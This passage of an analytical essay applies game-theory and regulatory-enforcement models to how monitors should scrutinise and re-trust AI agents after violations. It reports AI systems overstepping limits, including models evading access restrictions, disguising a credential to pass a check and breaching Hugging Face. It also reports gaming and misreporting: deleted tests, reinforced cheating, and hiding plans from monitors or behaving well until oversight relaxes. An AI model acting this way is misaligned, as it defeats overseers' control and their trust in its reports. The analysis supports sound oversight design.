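**Several equilibria.** Players have more reason to cooperate now if the next generation is likely to cooperate, because a clean record is then worth more. Suppose everyone expects the cutoff to rise by a small amount. The benefit of cooperating rises by *bπ*(1 − *π*) times that amount, while the loss to the player at the new cutoff rises by (1 − *π*) times it. If *bπ* is below 1, the loss rises faster and there is only one equilibrium. If *bπ* is above 1, the benefit rises faster, so expectations can reinforce themselves and there can be several equilibria.

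That alone does not guarantee several equilibria. Everyone cooperating is an equilibrium only if at least half of players are honest, and all strategic players defecting is an equilibrium only if *b* is at least 1/(1 − *π*). Both conditions hold when *π* is 60% and *b* is 3. Young players may then cooperate with unmarked partners 60%, 75% or 100% of the time, depending on what everyone expects.

Adding honest players makes full cooperation easier to reach, even though it lowers cooperation in the middle equilibrium. When the honest share rises from 60% to 65%, cooperation in that equilibrium falls from 75% to 68%. Li and Lukyanov describe this as honesty backfiring, and explain that more honest partners also means more people to exploit. But the middle equilibrium is unstable, as in Rasmusen's model, so it acts as a tipping point. When 60% of players are honest and people expect slightly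 more than 75% cooperation, more of them want to cooperate, and cooperation rises towards 100%. When 65% are honest, expectations only have to exceed 68%. Once more than two thirds are honest, full cooperation is the only equilibrium. More honest players would do harm only if their arrival moved everyone's expectations from the good equilibrium to the bad one, and nothing in the model would cause that shift.

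*Intergroup cooperation and reputation for honesty in an OLG framework* (Li and Lukyanov, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, contains a more reassuring result. When *b* is below 2 and enough players are honest, young strategic players should cooperate whatever they expect others to do. If *b* is 1.2, about 64% of players must be honest.

### Clearing marks

Li and Lukyanov also let the record forgive. If each mark disappears with probability *ρ* (rho) before its bearer's next meeting, defecting costs less and fewer young players cooperate. The formula they print for the chance of cooperation would imply the opposite in the example, a rise to 45% when a quarter of marks disappear. It does not follow from their own cutoff, which gives:

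*q* = *π*(2 − *b*)/(1 − *bπ*(1 − *ρ*))

Cooperation therefore falls from 37.5% to 32.9%, which is consistent with the paper's conclusion. If 45% of marks disappeared, no strategic player would cooperate.

The model is also inconsistent in assuming that an unmarked old player is honest with probability *π*. Some strategic players have marks, so the share of honest players among the unmarked must be larger than *π*. Applying Bayes' rule in the example raises the chance that an unmarked partner is honest from 30% to 36%. This makes cooperation more attractive, because partners are more likely to return it.

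| | Belief fixed at 30%, as in the paper | Belief updated by Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|
| Marks never cleared | 37.5% | 42.2% |
| A quarter of marks cleared | 32.9% | 34.1% |

The correction strengthens the case against clearing marks in this example, because clearing them now weakens both the deterrent and the evidence that a clean record provides.

Blume found that permanent marks can increase violations, whereas Li and Lukyanov found that clearing marks reduces cooperation. The difference comes mainly from how long a marked party remains active. Li and Lukyanov's players have only one meeting after a mark and would defect in it anyway, so clearing the mark cannot give them a reason to behave. Blume's players keep getting opportunities while marked, and losing the mark gives them something to protect again. An AI model that its developer replaces within months is closer to Li and Lukyanov's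 case, and an agent that works for years under one identity is closer to Blume's. Li and Lukyanov also assume that marks are never mistaken, which removes one of the usual arguments for deleting them.

### When exclusion discourages reports

The models so far assume that a violation is recorded whether or not anyone wants to report it. Ali and Miller (2016), in *Ostracism and Forgiveness*, ask whether victims would report a violation if one report permanently excluded the violator.

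In their example, Ann, Bob and Carol work together in pairs. Each pair meets at random times, and the third person learns what happened only if someone tells them. People can hide past meetings but cannot invent them. At each meeting, each partner chooses an effort *a*, which lowers their own payoff by *a*² and raises the other's by *a* + *a*². When both put in more effort, both are better off, but each is also more tempted to take the other's effort and give nothing back.

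Suppose Ann cheats Bob, and everyone is supposed to shun cheats for ever. Bob now has only his relationship with Carol to protect. If he tells Carol about Ann, she will realise that he has less to lose and lower her effort to a level at which he still has reason to cooperate. If he says nothing, Carol will make her usual effort, and he can cheat her.

Suppose meetings arrive at the same rate as future payoffs are discounted. Each pair could then sustain an effort of 1 without the third person. If all cheating became known automatically, the threat of losing both partners would support an effort of 2. If news spread only by word of mouth and victims always told the truth, the limit would be 1.25. At that level, though, Bob gets 2 by telling Carol the truth and 2.81 by hiding it and cheating her. He will tell the truth only if the usual effort is no more than 1, which the pairs could sustain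 without any reports.

Ali and Miller prove that when victims in their model can choose what to reveal, permanent exclusion never gives anyone more than they could get if each pair enforced its own cooperation.

Forgiveness restores the incentive to report. If Ann will eventually return, Bob would risk his future relationship with her by cheating Carol. Ali and Miller prove that temporary exclusion does better than permanent exclusion if *r* < 2*λ*(*n* − 3), where *r* is the discount rate, *λ* is the rate at which each pair meets and *n* is the number of people. This condition requires at least four people, and a larger group can meet it with less patient members. In their construction, each offender returns at a separate random time. If all offenders returned at once, temporary exclusion would do no better than permanent exclusion, because Bob could cheat Carol and still be forgiven together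 with Ann.

A monitor that automatically logs its agents' actions avoids this problem. Ali and Miller show in an appendix that permanent exclusion is efficient when all information reaches the others without anyone volunteering it. The problem returns when the record depends on strategic agents reporting one another. People can also stop reporting violations for a simpler reason, which is not part of the model. An engineer who relies on the coding agent may keep quiet about a deleted test if reporting it would mean losing the agent for good.

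Permanent exclusion may not work if logs are incomplete. Ali and Miller find that it works again if everyone can see when two people met and those people can prove what happened, because refusing to show the evidence then looks like guilt. If others can verify only the time of the meeting, the cheat and the victim will both claim that all went well. A log of two agents' work should therefore include what each of them did, as well as when they exchanged it.

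## Setting scrutiny by past violations

A monitor can also respond to a flag by keeping the system in use and checking it more closely until its conduct justifies a return to normal checks. Many regulators treat firms this way. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington used a simple model of this practice to explain why most American factories complied with environmental rules even though regulators seldom inspected or fined them. In his model, moving violators to a closely inspected group can make a small fine enough to secure some compliance.

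### Harrington's two groups

Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, describes the full scheme. The regulator rarely inspects firms in good standing, but it moves any firm it catches in a violation to a strict group, where it inspects more often and fines violators. A firm that passes an inspection in the strict group may return to good standing. Friesen assumes that all firms are alike and that inspections always give the right result.

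Suppose that compliance costs a firm 1 per period. The regulator inspects 10% of firms in good standing each period and 50% of those in the strict group, and it fines only firms in the strict group. A firm in the strict group that passes an inspection returns to good standing half the time. Firms give the next period 0.95 times the weight of the current one.

If there were no way back, the fine in the strict group would have to be 2, because a firm pays it for only half of its violations and saves 1 on each. The prospect of return lowers this. Consider a firm that violates whenever it is in good standing and complies whenever it is in the strict group. Let *E*₁ be its expected future costs when it is in good standing and *E*₂ its expected future costs in the strict group:

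*E*₁ = 0.95(0.9*E*₁ + 0.1*E*₂)

*E*₂ = 1 + 0.95(0.25*E*₁ + 0.75*E*₂)

The solutions are 4.97 and 7.58, so good standing is worth 2.61 to the firm. Complying in the strict group gives the firm a 25% chance of regaining good standing next period, which is worth 0.25 × 0.95 × 2.61, or 0.62. That covers most of the compliance cost of 1, and the expected fine has to cover the other 0.38. If inspections happen half the time, a fine of 0.76 is enough.

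In general, let *k* be the cost of compliance, *i*₁ and *i*₂ the inspection rates in the two groups, *u* the chance that a passed inspection restores good standing, and *δ* the weight on the next period. The lowest fine that secures compliance in the strict group is:

*k* / (*i*₂[1 + *δi*₂*u*/(1 − *δ*(1 − *i*₁))])

Each period, 10% of the firms in good standing enter the strict group and 25% of those in the strict group leave it. These flows balance when 29% of firms are in the strict group, and the regulator then inspects an average of 21% of all firms per period. If it spread the same number of inspections evenly and kept the fine at 0.76, a violation would cost a firm 0.16 on average and no firm would comply. Firms would not comply even if the regulator inspected all of them every period, since 0.76 is less than 1.

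However, the scheme secures compliance only 29% of the time, because firms in good standing always violate. The strict group does not deter them, because at worst a firm there has to comply at a cost of 1 per period, and it would pay the same to comply in good standing. Friesen therefore concludes that a regulator aiming for full compliance gains nothing from targeting.

This makes the basic scheme a poor fit for a monitor facing severe harm. With the payoffs used for the coding agent, the monitor would lose an average of 87 per task to an agent that violated on every task while in good standing, and would do better to exclude it. Harrington's regulator lacks that option because it can't easily shut down an industry.

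The result changes if being in the strict group costs a firm money whatever it does there. If membership cost slightly more than 3 per period on top of the cost of compliance, firms in the example would comply in good standing too, and the regulator would need no fine. A monitor that wants unflagged systems to comply therefore has to make closer scrutiny itself a large disadvantage to them.

### How quickly to restore good standing

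| Change to the example | Fine needed | Time in the strict group | Average inspection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 29% | 21% |
| Every passed inspection restores good standing | 0.47 | 17% | 17% |
| One passed inspection in 12 does | 1.57 | 71% | 38% |
| No passed inspection does | 2.00 | 100% | 50% |
| 2% inspections in good standing instead of 10% | 0.45 | 7% | 6% |
| Firms give the next period half the weight of the current one | 1.63 | 29% | 21% |

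An easy return lets the regulator manage with a smaller fine, but firms then spend less time in the only group where they comply.

A monitor who uses scrutiny to learn about a system faces a different trade-off, because a quick return to good standing improves incentives but provides less evidence. In the two-type example, a flagged agent needed 12 clean reviews before the monitor could accept its work unread. A firm in Harrington's example needs to pass only two inspections on average to return to good standing, and requiring about 12 would roughly double the fine needed, from 0.76 to 1.57. A monitor who doubts that the agent cares about good standing has little reason to offer a quick return.

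Friesen also found that the regulator could make fewer inspections by moving firms into the strict group at random instead of for violations. Firms would leave the group only by passing an inspection. With the fine of 0.76, the regulator could move 18% of firms in good standing into the strict group each period, inspect 45% of that group, and restore every firm that passed. Firms would still comply 29% of the time, but the average inspection rate would fall from 21% to 13%, because the regulator wouldn't inspect firms in good standing. Friesen notes that the scheme isn't feasible when the regulator wants a high compliance rate or compliance is expensive. It would also be a poor fit for most AI monitors, because they would learn nothing about how a system behaves while in good standing.

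These results rest on strong assumptions. *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Raymond, 1999) shows that Harrington's conclusions may fail when firms differ and the regulator doesn't know what compliance costs them. False alarms matter too, particularly if the regulator adds a third group for habitual offenders that firms can never leave. Such a group can greatly reduce violations when inspections are accurate, but if inspections sometimes wrongly flag firms that complied, every firm eventually ends up in it.

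### Evidence from regulators

The US Environmental Protection Agency runs a scheme of this kind for air pollution. It designates serious or repeat offenders as "high priority violators" and subjects them to more inspections and higher fines. The working-paper version of *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2018) describes a Texas oil refinery that was given this status in 2011 after a wrongly closed valve caused a leak. The next year, it was fined double the usual amount for a smaller release. The refinery left the status in 2013, after two investments in pollution control.

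To estimate what escalation achieves, the researchers modeled how plants decide when to invest in cleaner equipment, and fitted the model to seven years of data with over 2.3 million quarterly observations of plants. They then used it to calculate what would happen if the EPA fined all violators alike. The published version, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), estimates that pollution damage would rise by 164% if total fines stayed constant. To keep damage constant, the EPA would have to raise fines by 519%.

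Both figures depend on the model because the regulator did not abolish escalation anywhere. They also measure what escalation adds to an existing system, and further escalation might add little. The working paper estimates that making fines rise even faster for high priority violators would have only a small effect on pollution.

Being a high priority violator was itself a penalty. Blundell and colleagues estimate that plants disliked three months in that status as much as a fine of $10,900, perhaps because the status damaged their relations with local people. Harrington's basic model leaves out this penalty, which may help to explain why real firms in good standing comply when his do not.

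High priority violators also had more recorded violations than other plants, although Harrington's model predicts that firms in the strict group behave best. Plants in the strict group are probably worse to begin with, and more frequent inspections find more of their violations. A monitor who compared the two groups directly might therefore conclude that strict scrutiny had failed, even if it had made every plant in the strict group cleaner.

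Other field evidence gives weaker support for the same conclusion. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, cite Helland's finding that American pulp and paper mills faced more frequent inspections for one or two quarters after a discovered violation. They also cite Eckert's finding that inspections of Canadian petroleum storage sites deterred later violations only slightly.

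Inspecting the places with the worst records doesn't always prevent the most harm. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) studied a programme in which the American workplace safety regulator chose some inspections at random, which let them estimate how many injuries an inspection prevented. They calculated that the regulator could have prevented over twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where inspections would prevent the most. Inspecting those where they predicted the most injuries would have worked nearly as well. For an AI monitor, the gap between these two approaches might be larger, because closer review of an agent that hides its violations well could achieve less than closer review of a careless one.

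### Laboratory tests

Field studies miss violations that inspectors don't catch, but an experiment can record every choice. Cason and Gangadharan had 114 students at Purdue University play firms. In each period, a student either complied at a known cost or violated and risked a fine. Students in good standing faced a 20% chance of inspection and a fine of 50, while those in the strict group faced a 50% chance and a fine of 300. Each period had a 90% chance of being followed by another, which gave students a reason to think ahead.

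The researchers varied the cost of compliance and the chance that passing an inspection would restore good standing. The table shows the model's predicted violation rate for students in the strict group, followed by their actual rate.

| Cost of compliance | Passed inspection restores good standing 90% of the time | Passed inspection restores it 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0% → 15% | Not tested |
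| 100 | 0% → 18% | 0% → 22% |
| 200 | 0% → 37% | 100% → 49% |
| 375 | 100% → 64% | 100% → 81% |

The row for a cost of 200 is the main test. A violation in the strict group costs 150 on average, which is less than 200, so the fine alone shouldn't deter anyone. The model predicts that an easier return will reduce violations from 100% to zero, but they fell only from 49% to 37%.

Students in good standing violated 73% to 93% of the time, except when compliance cost almost nothing. At every combination of settings, they violated significantly more often in good standing than in the strict group. Cason and Gangadharan summarise an earlier experiment by Clark, Friesen and Muller (2004) that found a similar gap, with participants complying 12% of the time in good standing and 75% in the strict group. As in the black-mark model, a flagged party can be the safer one when all parties are alike and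 respond to incentives.

Cason and Gangadharan attribute the gap between prediction and behaviour to imperfect choice. Students were more likely to choose an option the more it paid, but they did not always choose the best one. Risk aversion explained none of the gap. A party that behaves this way would comply only about half the time if the fine in the earlier example were exactly 0.76, because complying and violating would then cost the same. The monitor would need to set the fine clearly above 0.76.

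The students also knew the inspection rates, the fines and the rules for returning to good standing, which an AI agent might not.

Another experiment is relevant to whether a monitor should check earlier or later actions after a flag. Cason and Gangadharan describe a study of tax audits by Alm and colleagues (1993), in which a person caught cheating faced audits of either later or earlier years. Compliance was lower when the audits covered later years, since people could cheat until they were caught and then report honestly while the extra audits lasted. This strategy did not work when the audits covered earlier years.

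After flagging a violation, the coding agent's monitor can review earlier tasks if it keeps logs. Pollution regulators can seldom do the same because they can't measure last year's emissions. Suppose the monitor reviews a random 5% of tasks and catches 80% of the violations in them, and each flag leads it to review the previous 20 tasks. If the agent violates on every task, the chance that the monitor reviews any given violation rises from 5% to about 58%. The earlier tasks also provide evidence that the agent cannot influence by behaving well after the flag.

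### Checking less once trust is established

Harrington's firms begin in good standing. A monitor could instead begin with strict scrutiny and relax it as the system earns trust. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies this approach in a simulated population of 100 agents. The agents play repeated two-player games and tend to copy strategies that earn more. The paper defines trust as reduced monitoring, as Bashir and colleagues do.

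In each round, an agent can pay to find out whether its partner cooperated. The trusting strategy checks every round until it has seen three more cooperative actions than uncooperative ones. After that, it cooperates and checks only a quarter of the time. If a check finds that the partner defected, the agent goes back to checking every round for the rest of the game and copies its partner's last move. The population also includes agents that always cooperate, always defect, or check every round. A fifth strategy exploits trust by cooperating until the checks become rare and then defecting.

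The trusting strategy did best in the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does. When checks had a moderate cost, it became the most common of the five strategies, and adding the two trust-based strategies to the population raised cooperation at every cost the researchers tried. It had little effect in coordination games, where each player wants to cooperate if the other does.

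Trust was more useful when agents occasionally made mistakes. A strategy that checks every round retaliates against every accidental defection, so a single mistake can end cooperation between two agents that use it. The trusting strategy doesn't check every round, so it misses most accidents and keeps cooperating. In the prisoner's dilemma, trust raised cooperation most when agents made mistakes in 2% to 3% of their actions. This gives a monitor a reason not to punish every flagged action that might be an accident, though a missed violation by an AI system could do far more harm than a lost round in a game.

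An exploiter can gain more when its partner checks less often after trust is established. In games of about 50 rounds, an exploiter gets away with about four defections on average if its partner checks 25% of the time, and about 21 if its partner checks 4% of the time. In the prisoner's dilemma, the lower rate of checking also led to less cooperation overall.

Perret and colleagues compare the exploiter with a scheming AI system that behaves well until its developers relax their oversight. The comparison is useful, but their numbers don't transfer to AI monitoring, because they chose the threshold of three and the checking rates, and the agents could not adjust them. Lost trust could never be regained in their model, so it doesn't address how a flagged system should earn trust back.

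### What developers did after violations in 2026

Several AI developers had to decide how much to trust a system after recorded violations in the summer of 2026. Their own reports describe what they recorded, what they restricted and why they lifted the restrictions.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model got around restrictions on outside access and posted results on a public site, although its user had told it to post them only internally. In another task, it disguised a credential to get past an automatic check. Earlier models had usually stopped when they met such obstacles.

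OpenAI paused access. It wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows each task throughout and can pause it. Before restoring limited access, the company replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misconduct than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since access returned.

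The model's return therefore depended mainly on a test of the safeguards rather than a run of good behaviour. That is a reasonable standard if the model will work only under those safeguards. Better safeguards catch a larger share of violations, so the earlier thresholds allow a higher violation rate. The report doesn't give the number of replays or the share of misconduct caught, so outsiders can't calculate how much higher. OpenAI also notes that a replayed model may not attempt the same misconduct again.

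In the Hugging Face case, agents returned to work twice after violations, and the first return went badly. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The people who later handled the first security incident did not know how significant this was. In early July, heavy activity by the agents brought down a shared internal service. The security team removed the exposed credentials, closed a known weakness and rebuilt the service, and the evaluations resumed. By July 8, the day the rebuild appears in OpenAI's timeline, agents had regained internet access and set up a new message board. They attacked Hugging Face within days. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the technical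 report shows that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

In this instance, the team repaired the weakness the agents had used without finding out why they were looking for weaknesses.

The second response was much stricter. OpenAI stopped its most capable models from running code or using tools with possible internet access in its research clusters, then reviewed each type of work separately before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by reward) for the latest models it intended to release. The company held back its largest planned training run for longer. It restarted that run on August 28, once new safety and security requirements were in place, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

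OpenAI also extended automated monitoring to all tool-using reinforcement learning and evaluations for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the monitor reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers.

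Before the attack, such monitoring covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but not these evaluations. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This claim is weaker evidence than it sounds because the company had improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident.

OpenAI treated the research model mainly responsible most harshly. OpenAI (2026) reports that it deactivated and encrypted the model and barred researchers from using it, and gives no condition for the model's return. The company never meant to release this model, so it lost relatively little by excluding it permanently. GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part, was already on sale, and OpenAI says the events did not affect the availability of its products. This difference in treatment may be justified, because the company found that its ordinary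 product safeguards could reduce attempts to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

OpenAI applied the strictest requirements to Astra, a model that had no part in the incident, because of what it might be able to do. In a test based on the intrusion, Sol tried to reach forbidden targets in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. Closer scrutiny of Astra was still reasonable, since the threshold for review falls as the possible harm rises.

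Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were running without some of their safeguards in a test environment that an outside company had misconfigured. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet.

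Anthropic paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, 2026). ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the return to testing came with better containment and monitoring, new rules for outside testers, and the reassignment of 150 product engineers to security. Anthropic lifted the restriction with these protections in place but before it had a full explanation of the incidents, since it was still reviewing them and planning an independent review with the evaluation group METR.

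According to a letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, Anthropic reported that the earliest incident took place in April and went undetected for about three months. OpenAI's disclosure of its own failure, not an internal flag, prompted Anthropic to begin searching its old transcripts two days later. In a later assessment, Anthropic writes that its tests before release had given no warning of misconduct this severe. It has since added tests for this kind of misconduct, including a misconfigured task that the model cannot solve within its permissions.

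In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters, which cited the *Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI had described the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, as better than Sol at staying within scope. The company acted on the new model's record in testing, before customers had access to it. By early October, it had not announced any conditions for releasing the model.

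Developers lifted each of these restrictions after building new safeguards, not after a set number of tasks without violations or a fixed probation period. The Texas refinery similarly left its status after investing in new equipment.

### What plays the part of a fine

A fine deters a firm because the firm expects it, dislikes it and can change its conduct to avoid it. Three things come close to this for an AI system.

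A lower reward in training can act as a penalty. If developers catch a violation and score it badly, training makes similar conduct less likely, whether or not the model thinks about consequences. But if a violation goes undetected and earns a reward, training can reinforce it. OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had then reinforced it.

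Harrington's formula suggests another remedy, which is to lower the cost of compliance. The fine needed is proportional to that cost, so halving it has the same effect as doubling the fine. For an agent in training, the equivalent of that cost is the reward it gives up by not cheating, which is greatest on tasks it cannot solve honestly. In the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the incident. OpenAI now rewards models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely, so they give up less reward by not cheating.

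Closer review or loss of work could also take the place of a fine, but studies have not yet shown that deployed agents care about either. If they don't, putting agents in a strict group can still catch more violations, but it gives them no reason to follow the rules so they can leave it. An agent that expects its developer to replace it soon also has little to gain from good standing, as in the last row of the table on Harrington's scheme.

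The third candidate falls on the developer. OpenAI says its new security work brought great cost and delays to its research, and experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing power for investigating the hack alone probably cost $4 million to $15 million. A developer remembers such losses and can plan to avoid them, so it is much more like Harrington's firm than its model is.

But in these cases the developer was also the inspector. Harrington's regulator loses nothing when it moves a firm to the strict group, whereas a developer that restricts its own model delays its own products, so it has a reason to look less hard, restrict less and restore access sooner. The incidents don't show that either company did so for this reason, and both accepted substantial delays. A customer or public regulator would have fewer conflicts of interest and could apply the two-group scheme to developers, for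 example by requiring outside review of every new model from a developer with a recent serious incident. To deter violations among developers in good standing, the review would have to burden them considerably more than the safeguards it was meant to encourage, and someone other than the developer would have to be able to find the violations.

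## Expired records, retrained models and new identities

Developers usually respond to a violation by changing the system, so the record then describes an earlier version. Suppose the coding agent's developer retrains it a week after Monday's flag and keeps the old name. The monitor has to decide how much of the evidence about the old weights applies to the new ones.

### Updating after retraining

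Let *ρ* now stand for the probability that retraining replaced the old disposition. If it did, the new disposition is as likely to be unreliable as that of any new agent, which is the monitor's prior. If it didn't, the old belief still holds. The monitor should average the two cases:

new belief = (1 − *ρ*) × old belief + *ρ* × prior

In the two-type example, one flag raised the chance that the agent was unreliable from 2% to 36%.

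| Confidence that retraining replaced the disposition | Chance that the agent is unreliable | Chance of a violation on the next task | Clean reviews needed before unreviewed use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36% | 11% | 12 |
| 50% | 19% | 6.1% | 9 |
| 90% | 5.4% | 2.1% | 3 |
| 99% | 2.3% | 1.2% | 0 |

The monitor has to be about 98% sure that retraining replaced the disposition before it stops reviewing. The review threshold, 1.25%, is only slightly above the 1.1% that the monitor expected of a new agent, so even a small chance that the old disposition remains is enough to keep the agent under review. Readmitting an excluded agent requires far less confidence. After two flags, 30% is enough to bring it back under full review.

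Good records expire by the same rule. Suppose a long clean record has convinced the monitor that an agent is reliable, and that 5% of new agents are unreliable instead of 2%. If the monitor thinks an update more likely than not replaced the agent's disposition, it should resume reviewing, even though nobody has flagged anything.

A provider may also change a model without telling its users. If the monitor thinks there is a 20% chance each month that the flagged disposition has gone, it would have to wait 19 months before trusting the agent enough to use it without review. Twelve clean reviews would justify the same trust and could be done in an afternoon, provided the agent doesn't behave better under review.

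### Retraining that removes only the flag

A developer who retrains an agent because of a flag will often train against the flagged behaviour, for example by penalising deleted tests. The penalty makes deletions rarer, but an agent can avoid it in several ways. It might learn to repair the code, to weaken a failing test instead of deleting it, or to delete tests only where a reviewer is unlikely to look.

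Evidence from 2025 and 2026 gives monitors reason to take the worse possibilities seriously. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that penalising a model for writing about cheating in its reasoning could lead it to keep cheating without writing down its plans. Models can also recognise many tests, and a drop in flags like GPT-6 Astra's may partly reflect weaker monitoring. This evidence doesn't show that retraining usually fails, but it does mean that a drop in the kind of flags the developer trained against is poor evidence that *ρ* is high.

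Suppose the monitor thinks there is an 80% chance that retraining fixed the agent and a 20% chance that it only stopped the agent from deleting tests. Rerunning Monday's task can't distinguish the two, because the agent would leave the test alone in either case. The monitor needs tasks that offer the same temptation in another form, such as a failing test that the agent could pass by loosening its tolerance. If a superficially fixed agent would cheat on 30% of these tasks, 10 clean reviews would lower the chance that the fix was superficial from 20% to under 2%. A developer can make such tasks easier to create by keeping some recorded incidents out of the training data.

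### When a limited record works better than a full one

Keeping old flags forever may do harm, even though readers can discount them for age. *Memory and Markets* (Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo, 2021) shows that a permanent record can shut down a market.

In their model, sellers' quality changes at random moments, and buyers' beliefs drift back towards the average by the same rule as above. Each buyer buys once, finds out whether the product was good, and leaves honest feedback. Suppose a good product is worth 2 to the buyer, a bad one is worth 0, and either costs the seller 1. If 40% of sellers are good, a buyer who knows nothing about a seller expects the product to be worth 0.8, so won't pay enough to cover the seller's cost of 1.

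If records are permanent, buyers know that a seller who has just sold a bad product is bad at that moment. Their estimate of the chance that the seller is good then rises towards 40% but never passes it, and nobody buys at 40%. Every good seller eventually turns bad, makes one bad sale and never makes another sale, even after becoming good again, so in the long run all trade stops.

Suppose the site deletes negative feedback after a fixed time and never shows positive feedback. Buyers can't tell a seller whose bad review has just expired from one who has sold good products for years. They buy from both, as long as enough of the sellers without a visible review are good. If a seller's quality is redrawn at random every 10 chances to sell, on average, the formulas of Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo imply that a negative review should last about 7 chances. In that case, 42% of sellers are active at any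 time, and 80% of the active ones are good.

A seller whose review has just expired has only a 20% chance of being good, so a buyer who knew about the review would refuse to buy. Hiding the review leads some buyers to take a bad risk, but their feedback identifies the sellers who have recovered, which benefits later buyers.

Positive reviews have to expire sooner than negative ones when the average seller isn't worth buying from. If good sellers' positive reviews stay visible for long, the sellers without reviews become worse on average, and buyers stop buying from them. In the example, positive reviews can last for at most 1.6 chances to sell. Positive reviews also lead to more positive reviews, because they keep a seller selling, while a negative review only keeps a seller out until it expires. The 2024 version, *Memory and Markets*, keeps this conclusion.

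The coding agent's monitor has less reason to delete old flags. An average new agent is worth using, so the estimate for an excluded agent will eventually return to an acceptable level even if the flags remain. The monitor will probably also assign many more tasks, so it can use what it learns from a trial, and it can run one while still seeing the whole record. Deletion is easier to justify in a public registry where each customer hires an agent only once.

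Lending gives another reason to forget. More than 90% of the 113 countries that had credit bureaus in 2007 limited how long the bureaus could report negative information about a borrower. *Bankruptcy* (Elul and Gottardi, 2015) studies such limits in a model where entrepreneurs borrow repeatedly for risky projects. Lenders in the model can't see how risky a borrower is or how hard the borrower works. A default damages a borrower's reputation so much that nobody will lend to them, partly because a borrower with little reputation left to protect would make little effort.

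Forgetting a default softens the punishment for failure, so borrowers make less effort to avoid it. But it also gives those who have failed a reputation worth protecting again, so they make more effort afterwards. According to *Bankruptcy*, some forgetting is best when borrowers have strong incentives and are patient, their average quality is not too low, and low effort does not waste too much. An earlier version, Elul and Gottardi (2007), adds that the government must enforce the rule, because no lender would willingly forget a default.

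The two models differ on whether records of success should be permanent. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo point out that Elul and Gottardi would forget defaults and remember successes for ever, which would end trade in Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's model when average quality is low. In Elul and Gottardi's lending model, borrowers work to keep a record of success. In the basic model of *Memory and Markets*, sellers can't affect their quality, so a lasting record of success only separates good sellers from the rest. A registry's designers would therefore need to know whether the agents' conduct depends mostly on effort and incentives or on dispositions that appear and disappear with updates.

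A third argument concerns how long a reputation can influence a strategic party. Ekmekci (2011), in *Sustainable reputations with rating systems*, considers a seller who meets a long series of buyers. A central system observes everything but shows buyers only a rating. Earlier work had shown that reputation effects eventually disappear in such games if buyers see the full history. For example, if a committed seller gets complaints on 1% of sales and a strategic one on 3%, buyers can tell them apart after several thousand sales, and the strategic seller can no longer gain by imitating the committed one.

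A rating with a limited number of levels can keep buyers uncertain about the seller indefinitely, so the seller always has a reputation to protect. Ekmekci's *Sustainable Reputations with Rating Systems* shows that a suitable rating can let the seller earn nearly as much as it could by publicly committing to its best strategy. The paper also describes finite ratings that benefit almost all buyers at the seller's expense. However, withholding history achieves nothing in this model unless buyers think the seller might be committed to a fixed strategy.

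Limited memory can also help honest experts who avoid the right action because it looks bad, like the mechanic who won't replace an engine even when it needs replacing. *Bad Reputation with Simple Rating Systems* finds that simple ratings with a finite memory do better in that case than a full record or no record.

### Why clearing marks hurts in other models

In the earlier examples, by contrast, Aperjis and colleagues found that randomly erasing flags did no better than a suitable strike limit, and clearing marks reduced cooperation in Li and Lukyanov's model. The results differ because the models make different assumptions about who carries a mark and what happens to them next.

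| Model | Effect of clearing marks | Assumptions that produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo | Restores trade | Sellers change over time, and buyers ignore the value of their feedback to others |
| Elul and Gottardi | Can improve effort | After a default, a borrower has little reputation left to protect |
| Ekmekci | Preserves incentives | The seller may be of a committed type, and a full record would reveal whether it is |
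| Aperjis and colleagues | No gain over simple counting | All systems are alike and never change, and the monitor can choose the strike limit |
| Li and Lukyanov | Reduces cooperation | A marked player has one meeting left and will defect in it |

The argument from changing types doesn't apply to an agent that has not changed since it was flagged. If the agent also ignores its reputation, the arguments about incentives don't apply either, and deleting the flag only destroys evidence. A monitor can keep a complete log for its own estimates while limiting what it publishes. Ekmekci's rating system, for example, receives every signal but issues only ratings.

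### New names

An AI system or its operator may be able to clear the system's record by changing its name. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) examines how much cooperation survives when anyone on the internet can take a new name for free.

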